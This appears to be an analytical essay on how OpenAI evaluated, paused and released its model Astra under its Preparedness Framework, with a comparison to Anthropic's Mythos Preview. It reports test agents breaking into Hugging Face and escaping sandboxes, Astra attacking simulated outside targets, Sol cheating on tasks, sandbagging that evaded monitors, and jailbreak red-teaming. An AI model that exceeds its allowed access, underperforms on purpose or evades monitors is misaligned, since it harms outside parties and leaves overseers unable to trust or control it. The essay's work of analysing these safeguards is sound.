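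The biology tests in the same OpenAI system card are much further from the actual harm than the cyberattack tests. To judge whether Astra had reached the Critical level in biology, evaluators gave it tasks such as predicting how small changes would affect a human protein that is not itself a threat. They used a survey of 14 outside experts to help set provisional pass marks. Some results for the lower level, High, were hard to interpret because Astra refused to answer some questions. On 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, where the pass mark was 80%, Astra scored 63% if refusals counted as wrong and 90% if they counted as right.

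Laboratory tests of breaking into software cover only part of an attack on an organisation. An intruder must also move through the network, evade the people monitoring it and cause harm before they respond. Astra averaged 52% on Irregular's tasks about evading detection, almost the same as Sol's 51%, even though it had improved greatly at finding and exploiting flaws.

OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes three catastrophes: an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of industrial systems or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars. Success in attacking browsers, phones, databases and operating systems is mainly evidence about the first. It is much weaker evidence about an attack on a power station, where old equipment and physical safety systems may make the attack easier or harder.

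None of these tests measures how much Astra would help human attackers against an organisation with its own security staff. Evaluators could measure this by building a copy of a company's network, putting defenders on duty and giving the model to half of a group of professional attackers. They would also have to consider what the defenders could do with the same model. In the expert-led tests, Astra wrote reports and fixes for the flaws it found, so its effect on real attacks depends partly on how fast software makers apply such fixes.

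### Four weeks from doubt to release

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, a conclusion it had come to the night before. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, suggested that this might be the first time a leading AI company had slowed development because of its own model's capabilities.

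For the Critical level, OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. However, OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that fell short of its new security requirements. The company could argue that it had not yet confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, and that it was specifying the necessary controls as it went. But it had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, and on 18 August it was still only planning to do so.

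Much of the delay came from a break-in by other OpenAI models in July, not from the threshold. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. Because of the doubt about Astra, the company also extended its monitoring from training and evaluation to every use of Astra with tools, and required the strictest security for all work with the model. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

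On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold and, in the same announcement, judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. It released the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

The safeguards are designed to stop both malicious users and a model that acts without permission. Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. Filters check for misuse, and a separate monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. The Next Web (2026) reports that the released version refuses to write even demonstration exploits, and that businesses must turn the model on themselves. OpenAI planned to give vetted security teams a less restricted version through a programme called Daybreak.

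Four outside organisations tried to defeat the safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that helped with exploits, and added protections against them. In 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had criticised the framework for not stating how much assurance the safeguards must provide. The system card therefore reports many test results but no standard that the safeguards had to meet.

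Tests of whether Astra would stay within its instructions gave mixed results. OpenAI built a test in which a model facing a nearly impossible task could cheat by attacking nearby systems. Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs and Astra never did. The UK AI Security Institute simulated a situation in which internet access seemed to be available by accident. Astra attacked simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. The institute could not tell how much of this behavior was due to Astra suspecting a simulation. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* concludes that Astra behaved better in OpenAI's tests, but this does not show it will respect limits everywhere.

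When testers told Astra to do badly on a test and hide the fact, OpenAI's monitors often failed to catch it. The company concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried this on its own. This weakens the case for placing any later model below a threshold because of low scores. It casts little doubt on the cyber verdict, since a model cannot produce a working exploit by underperforming.

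### Harm during the test itself

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so the testing itself caused harm.

OpenAI's threat models covered part of this route. The 2025 framework treated a misaligned model as a source of harm separate from a malicious user, and mentioned models that get past sandboxes and monitoring. But the feared result was that OpenAI would lose its ability to track and control other risks, not that agents would attack another company during a test. At the High level, the framework required safeguards against misalignment only for "large-scale internal deployment", which few readers would take to include an evaluation.

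OpenAI's practice had the same gap. It had mainly monitored models in use inside the company and its main training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. The Critical level required safeguards during development, but OpenAI had not placed any of its earlier models at that level. The threshold for those safeguards was too high for them to prevent the break-in.

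Good testing practice added to the danger. The framework asks evaluators to use the best available tools and a version of the model that almost never refuses requests, to see what a capable attacker could achieve. That version is also the most dangerous one to connect to the outside world, even by accident. Constantin points out that OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in three weeks, with safeguards deliberately lowered. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the protections on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in.

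The threat model for Astra closes much of this gap on paper. It includes attacks that Astra starts on outside systems without permission, and it applies during internal development as well as after release.

### Anthropic's restriction without a threshold

Anthropic never had a formal threshold for cyberattack ability. Earlier versions of its policy named cyber operations as an ability to investigate, but version 3.0 dropped this in February 2026. Williams and Freund found no explanation for the change and suggested that Anthropic may have come to think cyberattacks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

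Six weeks later, on 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would give Claude Mythos Preview only to a chosen group of technology and cybersecurity companies, because it feared the model's hacking ability. According to Axios' *OpenAI plans new product for cybersecurity use* (2026), Anthropic was the first AI company to restrict a new model in this way. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a step up from earlier models, especially in simulated attacks with many stages. The institute has tested cyber ability since 2023 and has made its tests harder as models improved.

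A company can therefore recognise a danger and act on it without a threshold, and having a threshold does not guarantee greater caution. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the institute's expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. Despite the similar scores, OpenAI, which had a cyber threshold, launched GPT-5.5 as an ordinary product, while Anthropic, which had none, restricted Mythos Preview. OpenAI's High level may even have made the release easier to justify, since it allows OpenAI to deploy a dangerous model once suitable safeguards are in place.

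Unlike Anthropic's decision, OpenAI's threshold required protections during development, before any customer could use the model. Outsiders could also compare the threshold's text with the company's conduct and see that OpenAI only partly paused development, although the text said "halt further development". By contrast, Anthropic could have opened Mythos Preview to everyone without departing from anything its policy said about cyberattack.
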